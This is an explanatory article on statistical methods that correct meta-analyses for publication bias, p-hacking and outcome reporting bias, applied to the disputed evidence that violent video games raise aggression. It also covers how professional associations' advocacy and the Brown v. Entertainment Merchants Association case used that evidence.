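P-curve and p-uniform use only the significant results, assuming that journals publish all of them. Significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and .05 if there is no effect, and bunch towards zero if there is one. With 20 people per group and a true effect of 0.50, about 72% of them fall below .025. With a true effect of 0.10, about 54% do, which is very hard to tell from the 50% expected if there were no effect.

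To estimate the effect, the analyst tries out candidate values of δ. For each study and each candidate, the analyst calculates

(chance of a result at least this large if the effect is δ) / (chance of a significant result if the effect is δ)

At the correct δ, these ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. P-curve and p-uniform differ mainly in how they measure evenness.

Both methods assume that all the studies have the same true effect. Suppose instead that each experiment has 20 people per group, and that half the experiments have a true effect of 0.50 and half have none. About 35% of the experiments with an effect will be significant in the predicted direction, but only 2.5% of those without one, so 93% of the published results come from experiments with an effect. The methods then give an estimate close to 0.50, although the average effect across all the experiments is 0.25. That estimate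 may be reasonable for the studies that reached significance, but a reader can easily mistake it for the effect of violent games in general.

For the reproducibility project, a large effort to repeat published psychology experiments, p-curve predicted from the original results that 91% of the replications would succeed, but only 36% did, according to *is z curve just another p curve* (2026). The blog post attributes the gap to differences in power, the chance that a study will detect its effect, but its author helped develop a competing method.

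Richard Morey and Clintin Davis-Stober made a more basic criticism in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure* (2025). They examined the p-curve tests, which researchers use to decide whether a set of p-values contains real evidence. Stronger evidence should never weaken a test's result, but in the p-curve tests it can, and Morey and Davis-Stober advised against using them. Simonsohn, one of p-curve's inventors, replied in *P-curve works in practice* (2025). He conceded that the tests could have the four faults identified but disputed that the faults mattered in practice.

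Van Aert and van Assen (2026), in *Correcting for publication bias in a meta-analysis with the p-uniform\* method*, presented a newer version that estimates how much the true effects vary (heterogeneity) and removes the resulting overestimation. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, tested it on simulated literatures and found that it behaved erratically on some of them, apparently because they contained few or no nonsignificant results.

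### Selection models

A selection model describes both the effects and the process that decides which studies appear. The simplest common version has three unknowns: the average effect μ, the spread of true effects τ, and a weight ω, the chance that a nonsignificant result appears relative to a significant one. The probability of seeing a published result d is proportional to

w × Normal(d; mean μ, variance τ² + SE²)

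where w is 1 for significant results and ω for the rest. A computer finds the values of μ, τ and ω that make the published results most probable.

If journals in the worked example also published one in ten of the results they had been rejecting, the average published result with 20 people per group would fall from 0.75 to 0.30. An analyst who knew the one-in-ten rate could count each of those extra results ten times and recover the true 0.10. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the rate, and if no nonsignificant results appear, there are none to count. The analyst then has to infer the missing results from the distribution of the significant ones, relying on the model's assumption that the true effects follow a bell curve.

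The model also assumes that whether a result is published depends only on which side of the threshold it falls. P-hacking, in which researchers adjust their analyses until they reach significance, breaks this assumption. *Modelling publication bias and p-hacking* (2019) argues that selection models capture publication bias almost perfectly but that p-hacking is much harder to model.

P-hacking can either increase or reduce the bias in a published average. Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, distinguished fast p-hacking, such as discarding a failed experiment and running it again, from slow p-hacking, such as dropping an outlier. In their model, fast p-hacking always makes the bias worse. Slow p-hacking makes it worse when journals select weakly but reduces it when they select strongly. In their worked example, a researcher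 who nudges a result from 0.58 to 0.63 adds an exaggerated result to the record, but it lowers the published average because that average is 0.75. Cai and colleagues estimated that p-hacking offset up to 54% of the selection bias in research on behavioural nudges, and worsened the bias by 27% in research on development aid and economic growth.

### Averaging over the methods

Robust Bayesian meta-analysis combines several corrections for publication bias instead of choosing one. The version that Bartoš, Maier and colleagues developed fits 36 models to the same studies. The models cover every combination of an effect or no effect, constant or varying effects, and nine treatments of publication bias: no correction, six selection models, PET and PEESE. Each model starts with a prior probability, which rises or falls according to how well the model predicted the observed results. The final estimate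 is the average of the models' estimates, weighted by their updated probabilities.

The result of averaging depends on which models are included. An early version had only two selection models, both of which treated significant results in either direction as equally publishable. On Bem's precognition data, it favoured an effect by odds of about 98 to 1. Adding four models in which journals prefer positive results reduced the odds to 1.9 to 1. With PET and PEESE included as well, the odds were about 2 to 1 against an effect, and the estimated effect was 0.04, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.21. The full set clearly does better, but averaging won't help if every model in it is wrong about how studies go missing.

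### What the simulations found

Since nobody can look inside every file drawer, methodologists test these corrections on invented literatures where they know the true effect. Carter, Schönbrodt, Gervais and Hilgard (2019), in *Correcting for Bias in Psychology*, ran the comparison that psychologists cite most. They varied five things:

- the true average effect, from zero to 0.8;
- how much true effects differed between studies;
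- the number of studies, from 10 to 100;
- the severity of publication bias;
- how much the simulated researchers used questionable practices, such as trying several outcomes.

This produced 432 combinations, and no method did best across all of them. Under publication bias, the ordinary average and trim-and-fill gave estimates that were too high and often found effects where none existed. P-curve and p-uniform overestimated the effect when true effects varied across studies. PET-PEESE was usually less biased, but its estimates varied widely around the true effect. The three-parameter selection model performed comparatively well, even with considerable heterogeneity. However, Bartoš, Maier and colleagues caution that simulations favor such models because the simulated journals select studies in roughly the way the models assume.

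Carter and colleagues advised reviewers to report several methods, ask which simulated conditions their literature most resembles, and explain how the conclusion would change under other plausible conditions. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* applies this advice to research that exposes people to subtle cues meant to activate a goal. The uncorrected average effect was 0.64. P-curve also gave 0.64, trim-and-fill 0.40, the selection model 0.30, PEESE 0.03 and PET −0.71. The researchers used the 2019 simulations to rule out any method whose false-positive rate could reach 20% under plausible conditions. Only PET and the selection model remained, and their estimates had opposite signs.

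So comparing methods can usefully show that the data don't settle the question. *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) objects that these comparisons often end without a clear conclusion. Such comparisons also let reviewers emphasise the method they like. A reviewer defending goal priming could quote 0.40, and a sceptic could quote 0.03.

In more recent simulations, Schimmack found that tests for publication bias often miss it even with 1,000 studies, if the true effects vary and the data don't fit a test's assumptions. He recommends estimating how much bias there is, with an interval, instead of testing whether there is any. But the intervals from selection models contained the true amount only about half the time. His preferred alternative, z-curve, gave accurate intervals in his simulations. It estimates what share of all the studies performed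 should have been significant and compares that with the share reported as significant.

Schimmack helped to develop z-curve, and this kind of conflict of interest is common. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe point out that the inventors of a method usually design the simulations that test it, and can easily choose conditions that suit it. They collected simulated literatures from four earlier studies into a public benchmark for all methods. On average, nearly every method was almost as likely to report a significant effect when there was none as when there was one. The exception was robust Bayesian meta-analysis. Bartoš helped to create that method, but the simulated literatures came from other researchers.

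### Corrected averages against large replications

When many laboratories repeat an experiment using a shared plan and publish the result whatever it is, their pooled estimate is largely free of publication bias. In 2020, Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson compared 15 such replications with meta-analyses of the same effects and found that the meta-analytic averages were nearly three times as large. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues then tested a wider range of corrections for publication bias on the same 15 pairs.

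| Method | Average estimate divided by average replication result | Typical error, in units of d |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.59 | 0.31 |
| P-curve | 2.37 | 0.29 |
| Trim-and-fill | 2.32 | 0.26 |
| Three-parameter selection model | 2.19 | 0.25 |
| PET-PEESE | 1.31 | 0.26 |
| Robust Bayesian meta-analysis | 1.16 | 0.16 |

PET-PEESE did well on average because its overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. For any single topic, it was about as far off as trim-and-fill. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis came closer, but in 12 of the 15 cases the evidence was too weak to say whether there was an effect.

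Treating the replications as the truth may understate how well the corrections work, though. In *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) ran a worst-case analysis of 13 of the 15 topics. They assumed that journals were infinitely more likely to publish significant results in the expected direction, so they threw those results out and averaged the rest. The average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but for eight of the topics the estimate was still larger than the replication's. They concluded that publication bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the meta-analyses and the replications.

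Differences in method could account for some of it. Lewis and a colleague had once repeated an experiment on category learning and got an effect of 0.17, compared with 1.49 in the original. After they removed several apparently minor differences in procedure, the effect rose to 0.71. The worst-case analysis also has a weakness, because it assumes that the nonsignificant results it uses are a fair sample of all nonsignificant results. If researchers chose their most favourable outcome and still fell short of significance, those results are inflated too. Correcting for such choices requires other information, such as the full list of outcomes each study measured.

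Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, suggest that the usual corrections fail partly because each estimates the severity of selection from the same small set of studies it is correcting. Their method instead assumes a severity, informed by evidence from many other meta-analyses. They tested it on two large replications with infants, one on babies' preference for the sing-song speech adults use with them and the other on whether infants prefer helpful characters. In the speech replication, the effect was 0.35, compared with a published average of 0.67. Correcting for publication bias made the forecasts better calibrated, and the team recommends doing it by default. But in the helpful-character replication, the 95% prediction intervals still contained fewer than 95% of the laboratories' results.

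## What remained of the violent-game effect after correction for bias?

Ferguson's *Evidence for publication bias in video game violence effects literature* (2007) reported publication bias in experiments on aggressive behaviour. Anderson and colleagues disagreed in their large 2010 review. They ran trim-and-fill on the studies they had collected and argued from the result that selective publication had little effect on the literature.

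When journals favor statistically significant results, trim-and-fill can leave most of the exaggeration in place, so a small correction is weak evidence that the bias is small. The 2010 review also relied on its search for unpublished studies, but that search had gaps. Ferguson later said that he had unpublished results at the time and that Anderson's team never asked him for them. He and Kilburn also named published null results that the review had missed.

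### The reanalysis of 2017

Much of the earlier dispute was about which studies to include. Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder (2017), in *Overstated Evidence for Short-Term Effects of Violent Games on Affect and Behavior*, avoided this dispute by using the 2010 review's own data. They separated experiments from cross-sectional surveys, and aggressive behaviour from aggressive feelings (affect) and thoughts (cognition). They also looked separately at the experiments that Anderson and colleagues had rated as meeting best practices. They applied funnel plots, Egger's regression, PET, PEESE and p-curve where there were enough studies.

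The experiments on aggressive behaviour matter most, because the causal claim rests on them. Their average effect was .21 before correction, .18 after trim-and-fill and .08 after p-curve. Taking their correction methods together, Hilgard and colleagues put the effect at .15 at most and possibly as low as .02.

| Estimate of the effect on aggressive behaviour | r | Equivalent d | Participants needed | Chance of detection with 140 participants |
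|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | .21 | 0.43 | 140 | 80% |
| Trim-and-fill | .18 | 0.37 | 190 | 69% |
| Upper end of the 2017 range | .15 | 0.30 | 270 | 55% |
| P-curve | .08 | 0.16 | 960 | 24% |
| Lower end of the 2017 range | .02 | 0.04 | 15,500 | 8% |

"Participants needed" is the number that gives an experiment an 80% chance of a significant result in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Four out of five of the best-practice experiments had fewer than 140 participants. Those experiments were somewhat too small if the uncorrected estimate is right. If the p-curve estimate is right, each had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting the effect, and a literature made up mostly of significant results is very hard to explain without selection.

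The reanalysis also cast doubt on one of the 2010 review's more persuasive findings, that better experiments show larger effects. When Hilgard and colleagues restricted the funnel plot to the best-practice experiments, nearly all the nonsignificant results dropped out and the remaining points were very lopsided. After correction for bias, these experiments showed no larger effects than the others. They also showed more signs of bias, and Hilgard and colleagues suspected that the 2010 criteria had in effect selected experiments that had significant results.

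This selection could happen without dishonesty. Someone has to judge whether a game was violent enough or a measure suitable, and may see an experiment's flaws more easily after learning that it failed. The effect on the average can be large. Suppose the true correlation is .08 and every experiment has 140 participants. About 15% of the experiments will find a significant correlation in the predicted direction (using the usual two-sided threshold), and those correlations will average .21, which is the uncorrected figure. Most of the real experiments were smaller, so their significant results would exaggerate the correlation more, and even incomplete selection could have raised the average from .08 to .21.

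This subset also had an unusual number of p-values between .01 and .05, and its p-curve was roughly flat. That could mean violent games have no short-term effect, but p-hacking can also flatten the curve when an effect is real. P-curve can't distinguish these explanations, and *Modelling publication bias and p-hacking* cites evidence that the method isn't reliable when researchers p-hack. So the .08 is better read as a sign that the true effect is probably well below .21 than as a measurement of that effect.

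Bias was easier to detect in the experiments on aggressive feelings than in those on aggressive behaviour. *The Overestimation of Violent-Video-Game Effects in Experiments* (Hilgard, 2016), a conference summary of the same work, reported that Egger's test was significant across all the experiments on feelings, but only in the best-practice subset of those on behaviour. Corrections greatly reduced the estimates for feelings, and the estimates for some experimental outcomes fell as low as zero. The cross-sectional correlations appeared largely free of publication bias.

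### The reply from the original authors

Two of the 2010 authors, Bushman and Anderson, responded with a new collaborator, Sven Kepes, in *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern* (2017). They conceded that selective publishing seemed to have harmed the field's knowledge of violent games, a considerable shift from the 2010 position, but they thought the damage was modest. They removed outliers, reran trim-and-fill with a model that allows effects to vary across studies, averaged the five most precise studies, and fitted a selection model. Many of the resulting estimates were close to the uncorrected ones, and they concluded that the laboratory effect was still informative for theories of aggression.

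How reassuring these results are depends on what each check could have detected. Averaging only the most precise studies reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it, because those studies also had to be published. If the true effect is .08 and journals print only significant results, published experiments with 300 participants each will still average .15.

The selection model is a harder case because its result depends on publication probabilities that Kepes and colleagues assumed instead of estimating from the data. Assuming them is sensible when there are too few studies for a reliable estimate. Suppose again that the true effect is .08 and each experiment has 140 participants, and that nonsignificant results are one-tenth as likely to be published as significant ones. The published average will be about .16. An analyst who assumes that nonsignificant results are half as likely to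 be published will correct the average only to .13, and may conclude that bias hardly matters.

Hilgard had this worry about the reply, though he admitted he knew less about the selection model than about the other checks. His own preferred methods also have weaknesses. PET tends to overcorrect when an effect is real, and neither PET nor PEESE can distinguish bias from other causes of small-study effects.

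Both papers accept that selective publication inflated the estimates from experiments, whereas in 2010 the dispute was over whether there was any bias worth correcting. Hilgard thought the remaining question was whether there was a little bias and a medium-sized effect or a lot of bias and no effect, and that a reader's answer would depend partly on the correction method.

### When researchers choose among their own outcomes

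There is also good reason to suspect outcome reporting bias in psychology. *Correcting for outcome reporting bias in a meta-analysis* (van Aert and Wicherts, 2023) cites a survey in which 63% of US psychologists admitted leaving some of a study's measures out of a paper, and most of those thought it defensible. A comparison of 32 psychology experiments with their original plans found that 72% of the published papers reported fewer outcomes than planned.

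Violent-game researchers have many such choices. For the noise-blast measure alone, they can score loudness, duration or some combination of the two, over all the rounds or only some of them.

Reporting only the largest of several outcomes inflates the effect more when there are more outcomes, and less when the outcomes are strongly correlated. If two questionnaires give nearly the same result, choosing the larger one adds little. In simulations with 40 participants and no true effect, van Aert and Wicherts found that this practice produced an average correlation of up to .23 when there were many unrelated outcomes.

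Their correction, called CORB, uses this pattern. It assumes that all the outcomes in a study have the same true effect, so that they differ only by chance. The expected variance between them is then

variance between outcomes = SE² × (1 − c)

where SE is the study's standard error and c is the correlation between outcomes. CORB fits a line through the studies' results, with this variance (or its square root, the standard deviation) on the horizontal axis. The intercept is the predicted result of a study whose outcomes all agree, which would leave its researchers nothing to choose between.

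Van Aert and Wicherts tried the method on 40 experiments from the 2010 review, using the data that Hilgard and colleagues had made public. These experiments measured aggressive thoughts, so the result doesn't bear directly on behaviour. The uncorrected average was .200. With the variance on the horizontal axis, the average fell to between .153 and .158, depending on how they estimated the variance. With the standard deviation, it fell to between .091 and .114, and the confidence intervals either included zero or barely excluded it. In their simulations, the standard-deviation version was accurate when there was no true effect but could be too low when the effect was medium-sized and varied a lot between studies. They recommended reporting the results of both versions when researchers don't know which situation applies.

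They concluded that at least a small effect remained, using the common convention that .10 is small, but two of their six corrected estimates are slightly below .10.

The analysis can't show that the fall from .200 was due to choosing among outcomes. Each of the 40 experiments contributed a single result, and the correlations between the unreported outcomes were unknown, so Van Aert and Wicherts assumed one correlation, c = .7, for all of them. The variance between outcomes is then always 0.3 × SE². PEESE uses SE² itself, and multiplying every value on the horizontal axis by 0.3 makes the line steeper without moving its intercept, so the two methods give the same result. Van Aert and Wicherts acknowledge this equivalence for their simplest estimator, and the same reasoning makes its standard-deviation version equivalent to PET.

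The experiments on aggressive thoughts show a small-study effect, and choosing which outcomes to report is only one of its possible causes. To isolate that cause, a reviewer would need the outcomes that the researchers measured but did not report.

### How bad would the bias have to be?

All these corrections try to estimate how much selection took place. Mathur and VanderWeele (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Publication Bias in Meta-Analyses*, asked instead how much it would take to explain the effect away. They call a study affirmative if its result is positive and significant, and suppose that affirmative studies are η times as likely to be published as the rest. To undo the selection, they count each non-affirmative study η times. If the true effect is the same in every study, the corrected average is

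(W₁ × m₁ + η × W₂ × m₂) / (W₁ + η × W₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the affirmative and non-affirmative studies, and W₁ and W₂ are their total weights. As η rises, the corrected average moves towards m₂ and never goes below it. The worst case, which Lewis and colleagues used in their comparison with large replications, is therefore m₂.

For 75 studies of aggressive behaviour from the 2010 review, the uncorrected average was .18 in a version of the model that lets true effects vary between studies. The non-affirmative studies averaged .08, with an interval from .05 to .12. Since .08 is above zero, no amount of this kind of selection could reduce the average effect to zero. The average would fall to .10 only if journals were 30 times as likely to publish an affirmative study as a non-affirmative one, though the lower end of its confidence interval would reach .10 if they were only about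 four times as likely.

The positive .08 is stronger evidence of an effect than it may look. If there were no true effect and journals selected only by significance, the non-affirmative studies would average slightly below zero. With 140 participants per study, a true effect of .15 would produce an average of .09 among these studies.

But the worst case for publication bias is far from the worst case for all bias, because studies can go wrong in ways other than selection by significance. If researchers measure three unrelated outcomes, report only the best one and still miss significance, their results will average about .06 with 140 participants even though the true effect is zero. Also, some of the 75 studies were surveys, and giving surveys different weights doesn't adjust them for sex or earlier aggression.

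### Averages and shares

In a separate 2019 article, the same two researchers suggested that the rival meta-analyses disagreed less than their authors thought. Reviewers usually report the average effect and whether it differs from zero. When true effects vary, the average doesn't show what share of them are positive or what share are large enough to matter. The two researchers estimated those shares for the rival meta-analyses and concluded that the effects were mostly positive and "almost always quite small".

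Their selection model, which corrected the 2010 data for publication bias, put the average effect at .14, with an interval from .11 to .16. It implied that nearly 100% of the true effects were above zero, 76% above .10 and 10% above .20. These figures fit a bell curve centred on .14 with a standard deviation of about .05. Zero is nearly three standard deviations below the centre, so almost none of the curve is negative, and .20 is a little more than one standard deviation above the centre.

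Ferguson objected that the 100% was plainly false, since some studies in the review had reported negative effects. The objection confuses a study's result with the true effect it estimates. If the true correlation is .08, an experiment with 140 participants will still find a negative correlation about 17% of the time.

A better objection is to the word "true", which in a meta-analysis describes the effect a study would have found with unlimited participants and the same methods. In a well-run experiment, that is the causal effect of the game on the measure, but in a survey it is a correlation, including any part that comes from sex, family or earlier aggression. So although 76% of the effects exceed .10, violent games don't necessarily raise aggression by that much in 76% of settings.

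The shares also depend on how the bias arose. *Modelling publication bias and p-hacking* contrasts an editor who rejects studies with high p-values with a researcher who can push any study to significance. The editor changes the mix of true effects that readers see, because studies of larger effects are significant more often. The researcher publishes everything, which inflates the results but leaves the mix of true effects unchanged. A model that assumes editorial selection can therefore give the wrong shares if much of the bias came from p-hacking.

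Aaron Drummond and James Sauer, who wrote the 2020 longitudinal review with Ferguson, rejected the attempt to reconcile the reviews. In *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence that violent video game content*, they argued that it meant treating the reviews as equally rigorous and assuming that even tiny effects are real. They thought that the 2010 review overstated the evidence and that the corrected estimates from the 2017 reanalysis agreed closely with the small effects in Ferguson's 2015 review. They compared these effects with the statistically significant but nonsensical ones in research on extrasensory perception, and dismissed both as practically meaningless.

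Mathur answered that their corrections didn't deal properly with variation between studies. A draft of the reply had counted the results with p-values between .01 and .05 and compared their share with an expected 4%. She pointed out that 4% is right only if every true effect is zero, and that real effects put more results in that range. She is right, but whatever the true effect, a study has at most about a 24% chance of producing a p-value between .01 and .05 in the predicted direction. So if much more than a quarter of the results in a large literature fall in that range, differences in the true effects can't explain it.

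Mathur also objected to the emphasis on laboratory experiments. A typical one has people play a game for half an hour and then measures aggression by, say, how much hot sauce they put on someone else's food. She doubted that this shows much about how years of play affect real violence, and thought a careful comparison of violent and nonviolent people could be more informative. She added that small effects could still matter across a large population. She found the comparison with extrasensory perception weak, because it is far more plausible that violent games affect aggression than that anyone can sense the future.

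The low plausibility of psychic powers is a good reason to dismiss a small effect in studies of extrasensory perception, but not in studies of games. It also makes the psychic literature a useful control, because the significant averages there show how large an effect researchers can produce through selection and flexible analysis alone. If violent-game experiments yield an effect of about that size after correction, the result alone can't show that games contributed anything. The case for a real effect then depends mostly on Mathur's argument about plausibility, and people will differ about how plausible the effect was to begin with.

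### Surveys, long-term studies and experiments

Hilgard and colleagues found little publication bias in the cross-sectional research, which is unsurprising because surveys are often large. If the correlation is .15, a survey of 1,000 people will find it significant more than 99% of the time, so a journal that printed only significant results would reject almost none of these surveys. Choosing the best of three unrelated measures would add only about .03 to the correlation by chance. These kinds of selection are therefore unlikely to have created the association between violent games and aggression in surveys. But some measures of aggression may be more closely related to violent games than others, and researchers may have favoured those. In a large survey, that choice can move a p-value from above .05 to far below it, leaving no cluster of values just under .05 for a test to detect. Correcting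 for missing results also can't show whether the games came before the aggression.

Longitudinal studies provide better evidence on that question, but the 2010 collection had too few of them for Hilgard and colleagues to estimate the bias. They accepted those results for the time being. Hilgard thought hundreds of hours of play over a year were more likely to have an effect than a single 15-minute session. But small biases matter more in longitudinal studies because the effects are smaller. An extra .03 makes little difference to a survey correlation of .20, but it would be around half of the adjusted effects of .06 to .08 in the later longitudinal reviews.

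For the experiments, the corrections removed most of the grounds for confidence in an effect near .20 but did not establish a better estimate. Hardly any laboratory could detect an effect of .02, while a study with a few hundred participants would often detect one of .15. More reanalysis of the same small experiments is unlikely to narrow that range, because the correction methods rest on different assumptions about unpublished results. A single experiment with 1,000 participants, published regardless of its result, would have a margin of error of about .06 and could distinguish .02 from .15. Hilgard and four colleagues later ran a new experiment and found no effect of game violence on aggressive behaviour. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Study Finds No Evidence That More Violent, Difficult Video Games Spur Aggression*, they suggested that researchers may need to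 reconsider whether having people play violent games in a laboratory is a useful way to study the causes of aggression.

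## How did advocacy affect the violent-media evidence?

Long before anyone had corrected the laboratory experiments for publication bias, medical and psychological associations told legislators that violent media clearly harmed children. Critics say this advocacy overstated the findings, influenced which findings researchers produced, and slowed the correction of mistakes. The evidence for overstatement is much stronger than the evidence for the other two claims.

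### From a chart to a policy statement

In March 2000, a year after the Columbine school shooting, Craig Anderson told a US Senate committee that heavy exposure to media violence was a major cause of the country's high rate of violence. That July, six associations signed the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Joint Statement on the Impact of Entertainment Violence on Children* (2000) for a summit in Congress. They declared that "well over 1000 studies" pointed to a causal connection between media violence and aggression in some children. They were more careful about video games because the studies were only preliminary, but they thought games might prove more harmful than television.

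The next year, Bushman and Anderson published a chart that compared the correlation between media violence and aggression with nine others, mostly from medicine. Smoking and lung cancer had the strongest correlation, at about .40, and media violence and aggression were second, at .31. The correlations for passive smoking, lead exposure, condom use and calcium intake were all weaker. Bushman and Anderson asked why people who accepted those links would question this one.

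Other advocates soon borrowed the comparisons. In 2001, the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) issued a statement that ranked media violence above passive smoking and lead (quoted in *Psychiatrist Helps Pediatricians Develop Antiviolence Statement*, Psychiatric News). In 2005, Senator Hillary Clinton used the lead comparison to promote a bill that would have fined shops for selling mature-rated games to minors (Markey and Ferguson, *Teaching Us to Fear*, 2017). She applied the comparison to games, but the chart's .31 came from Paik and Comstock's 1994 review of television.

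By 2009 the AAP had moved up to the strongest comparison on the chart, cigarettes and lung cancer. It described the link between screen violence and aggression as nearly as strong, according to ABC News' *Pediatricians Fault Media Violence and Sex* (2009). It also called media violence a cause of real-life violence, though almost none of the research had measured real-life violence. The estimates for games were further from smoking's .40. Anderson and Bushman found .19 in 2001, and Jerz's Literacy Weblog's *An update on the effects of playing violent video games* (2004) quotes a later estimate of .26 from Anderson.

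### What was wrong with the smoking comparison

In *Smoke and mirrors*, Cliff (2026) traced the chart's figures to their sources. The smoking figure came from a 1950 study, although researchers had five more decades of evidence by 2001. The .31 for media violence was the highest estimate he could find. Some of the weaker correlations were also oddly chosen. The .10 for homework and achievement applied only to social studies, while the same source gave .22 for mathematics and .19 for several subjects combined.

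The comparison would have been flawed even with better figures, because a factor that greatly changes the risk of a rare outcome can still correlate only weakly with it, as aspirin does with heart attacks. Suppose half of all adults smoke, and 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers eventually develop lung cancer. Across the whole population, smoking and cancer would correlate at only .20. The 1950 study, however, compared lung-cancer patients with other patients, so cancer was far more common in its sample than among the public. In a sample with equal numbers of people with and without cancer, the same tenfold difference in risk gives a correlation of .47.

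Suppose that half of all children watch a lot of violence, and call the more aggressive half of children "aggressive". A correlation of .31 means that about 65% of the heavy viewers and 35% of the others are aggressive, so heavy viewers are less than twice as likely to be aggressive. Yet .31 is higher than the correlation of .20 for smoking across the whole population.

Cliff prefers a 2025 estimate of .753 for smoking, but that estimate has the same problem. In the example above, the correlation couldn't exceed .24 even if every case of cancer occurred in a smoker. So .753 probably doesn't describe individuals in the general population.

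The AAP's count of studies was also unreliable. In 2001 it said that more than 3,500 studies had examined media violence and violent behaviour, and that all but 18 had found a positive relationship. But in 2008 the communication researcher James Anderson analysed an archive of media-effects research going back to the 1920s, and it held 966 articles (Olson and Kutner, 2015, *Viewpoints and Flashpoints in the Study of Video Game Violence and Aggression*). The figure of 18 is hard to believe even if the effect is real. If the true correlation were .20 and each study had 140 participants, nearly 1,200 of 3,500 studies would miss statistical significance, and about 30 would find a negative correlation.

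### The resolution of 2005

The American Psychological Association relied heavily on one research group in its 2005 *Resolution on Violence in Video Games and Interactive Media*. It stated that research on violent games suggests they increase aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings. For this it cited five works, four of which Craig Anderson wrote or co-wrote. The long reference list omits Sherry's 2001 meta-analysis, which had found a smaller effect for games than for television.

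Some of the works on the list were advocacy. The APA cited Anderson's Senate testimony alongside published studies as evidence that violent media increase hostility. It also suggested that practising violence in a game may do more harm than watching it, citing learning theory and the psychologist Elizabeth Carll's 1999 testimony to New York state senators. Carll (2006) then presented the resolution, which relied partly on her own and Anderson's earlier testimony, in new testimony to the US Senate.

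The APA resolved to campaign for less violence in games marketed to children. According to Game Developer, the games industry's trade association replied that the APA hadn't looked carefully enough at research that challenged its view. The trade association had an obvious interest in making this criticism, but the omission of Sherry's review supports it.

### Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association

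Also in 2005, California banned the sale or rental of certain violent games to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $1,000, and required a label on their packaging. The industry sued, and the lower courts ruled against the state. The appeals court also rejected the label because it forced retailers to carry a message that wasn't purely factual, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains.

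Researchers joined both sides when the case reached the Supreme Court. Leland Yee, the state senator behind the law, filed a brief that included a statement, signed by 115 people, that violent games harm children. Another 82 scholars signed a brief supporting the industry and disputing the evidence.

In June 2011 the Court struck down the law, seven to two. Because games are protected speech, California had to show that they directly harmed minors. The majority wrote, as quoted by Olson and Kutner, that the studies "do not prove that violent video games *cause* minors to *act* aggressively". It thought the studies showed at best a correlation between violent games and tiny effects, such as children choosing louder noises just after playing, and that other media, including cartoons, had similar effects.

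Markey and Ferguson cite the ruling to support their view that much of this research is poor. In 2014 Bushman and a co-author replied that the Court had decided the case on free speech, not science. But the science mattered to the decision because the free-speech test required evidence of harm. The test was also demanding, so California's failure to meet it doesn't mean that violent games have no effect.

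Justice Stephen Breyer dissented and would have deferred to California's legislators. He quoted both the 2000 joint statement and the 2005 resolution, and treated them as expert support for the studies. That support was hardly independent, since the 2005 resolution relied heavily on Anderson's work.

### The task force of 2015

Stetson University's *No Link Between Video Games, Violence* reported that a group of scholars, including criminologists, wrote an open letter asking the APA to reconsider its 2005 position. The APA's new task force reviewed the existing meta-analyses, searched for studies published from 2009 to 2013, and pooled the results. The APA release in PsyPost's *Review confirms link between violent video games and aggression* (2015) reported a consistent relation between violent video games and aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings.

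The Psychologist's *Our struggle between science and pseudoscience* (2016) reported criticism that the APA had not been transparent and had stacked its 2015 task force with people who had conflicts of interest. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that the task force's estimates were wrong. Repeating the analysis is a better test, which Ferguson, Copenhaver and Markey attempted in *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force* (2020).

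"Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force on Violent Media" reports difficulty reproducing the task force's meta-analysis. Some of the included studies didn't seem to contain relevant data, and the task force had left out many other available studies. In the paper's own analysis, violent games had negligible relationships with aggressive and helpful behaviour, small ones with aggressive thoughts and feelings, and stronger ones with desensitisation (a weaker reaction to violence). The paper concludes that poor methods and researchers' expectations had raised the estimates, especially in experiments.

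These results are mixed, but Ferguson summarised them more simply in the Association for Psychological Science's *Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2020), saying that violent games "do not appear to be linked to aggression". He and Markey had taken a public position before they began, in their 2017 book *Moral Combat: Why the War on Violent Video Games Is Wrong*.

Sceptics wrote official statements too. The APA's media psychology division published *Societal Violence and Video Games*, in which Ferguson, Klisinan and colleagues (2017) told officials and journalists not to blame games for violent crimes. They also rejected comparisons with cigarettes, but accepted that scholars could reasonably disagree about milder aggression. Ferguson chaired the committee that wrote the statement. Of the 26 works cited, six were by committee members and only one was from Anderson's group.

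The APA's 2020 revision of its statement on video game violence mainly changed the emphasis. The APA hadn't linked games to violent crime in 2015 either, and in 2020 it still affirmed the link with aggression. Technology Liberation Front's *The APA's Welcome New Statement on Video Game Violence* (2020) nevertheless welcomed the revision as a gradual reversal. PCGamesInsider.biz reported that the APA had found a small connection with "violent behaviour", which was the confusion the revision was meant to prevent.

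### What the experts believed

Brad Bushman, Mario Gollwitzer and Carlos Cruz surveyed two groups of media scholars, along with paediatricians and parents, to try to settle whether experts agreed. They reported that 66% of the scholars agreed or strongly agreed that violent games increase aggression in children, and called this a broad consensus.

The survey's statement didn't define aggression or specify the size of the effect. A scholar who expected slightly more shouting (an r of .05) could agree with it, and so could one who expected many more fights. The survey also had no option for people without an opinion. *Consensus on Media Violence Effects* (Anderson, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2015), a supportive comment, acknowledged this omission. Yet its chart relabelled "neither agree nor disagree" as "don't know", which doesn't fit scholars who knew the research and found it inconclusive.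 How analysts treat neutral answers can change the result considerably. If half of the 34% who didn't agree chose the neutral answer, leaving out those answers would raise agreement from 66% to 80%.

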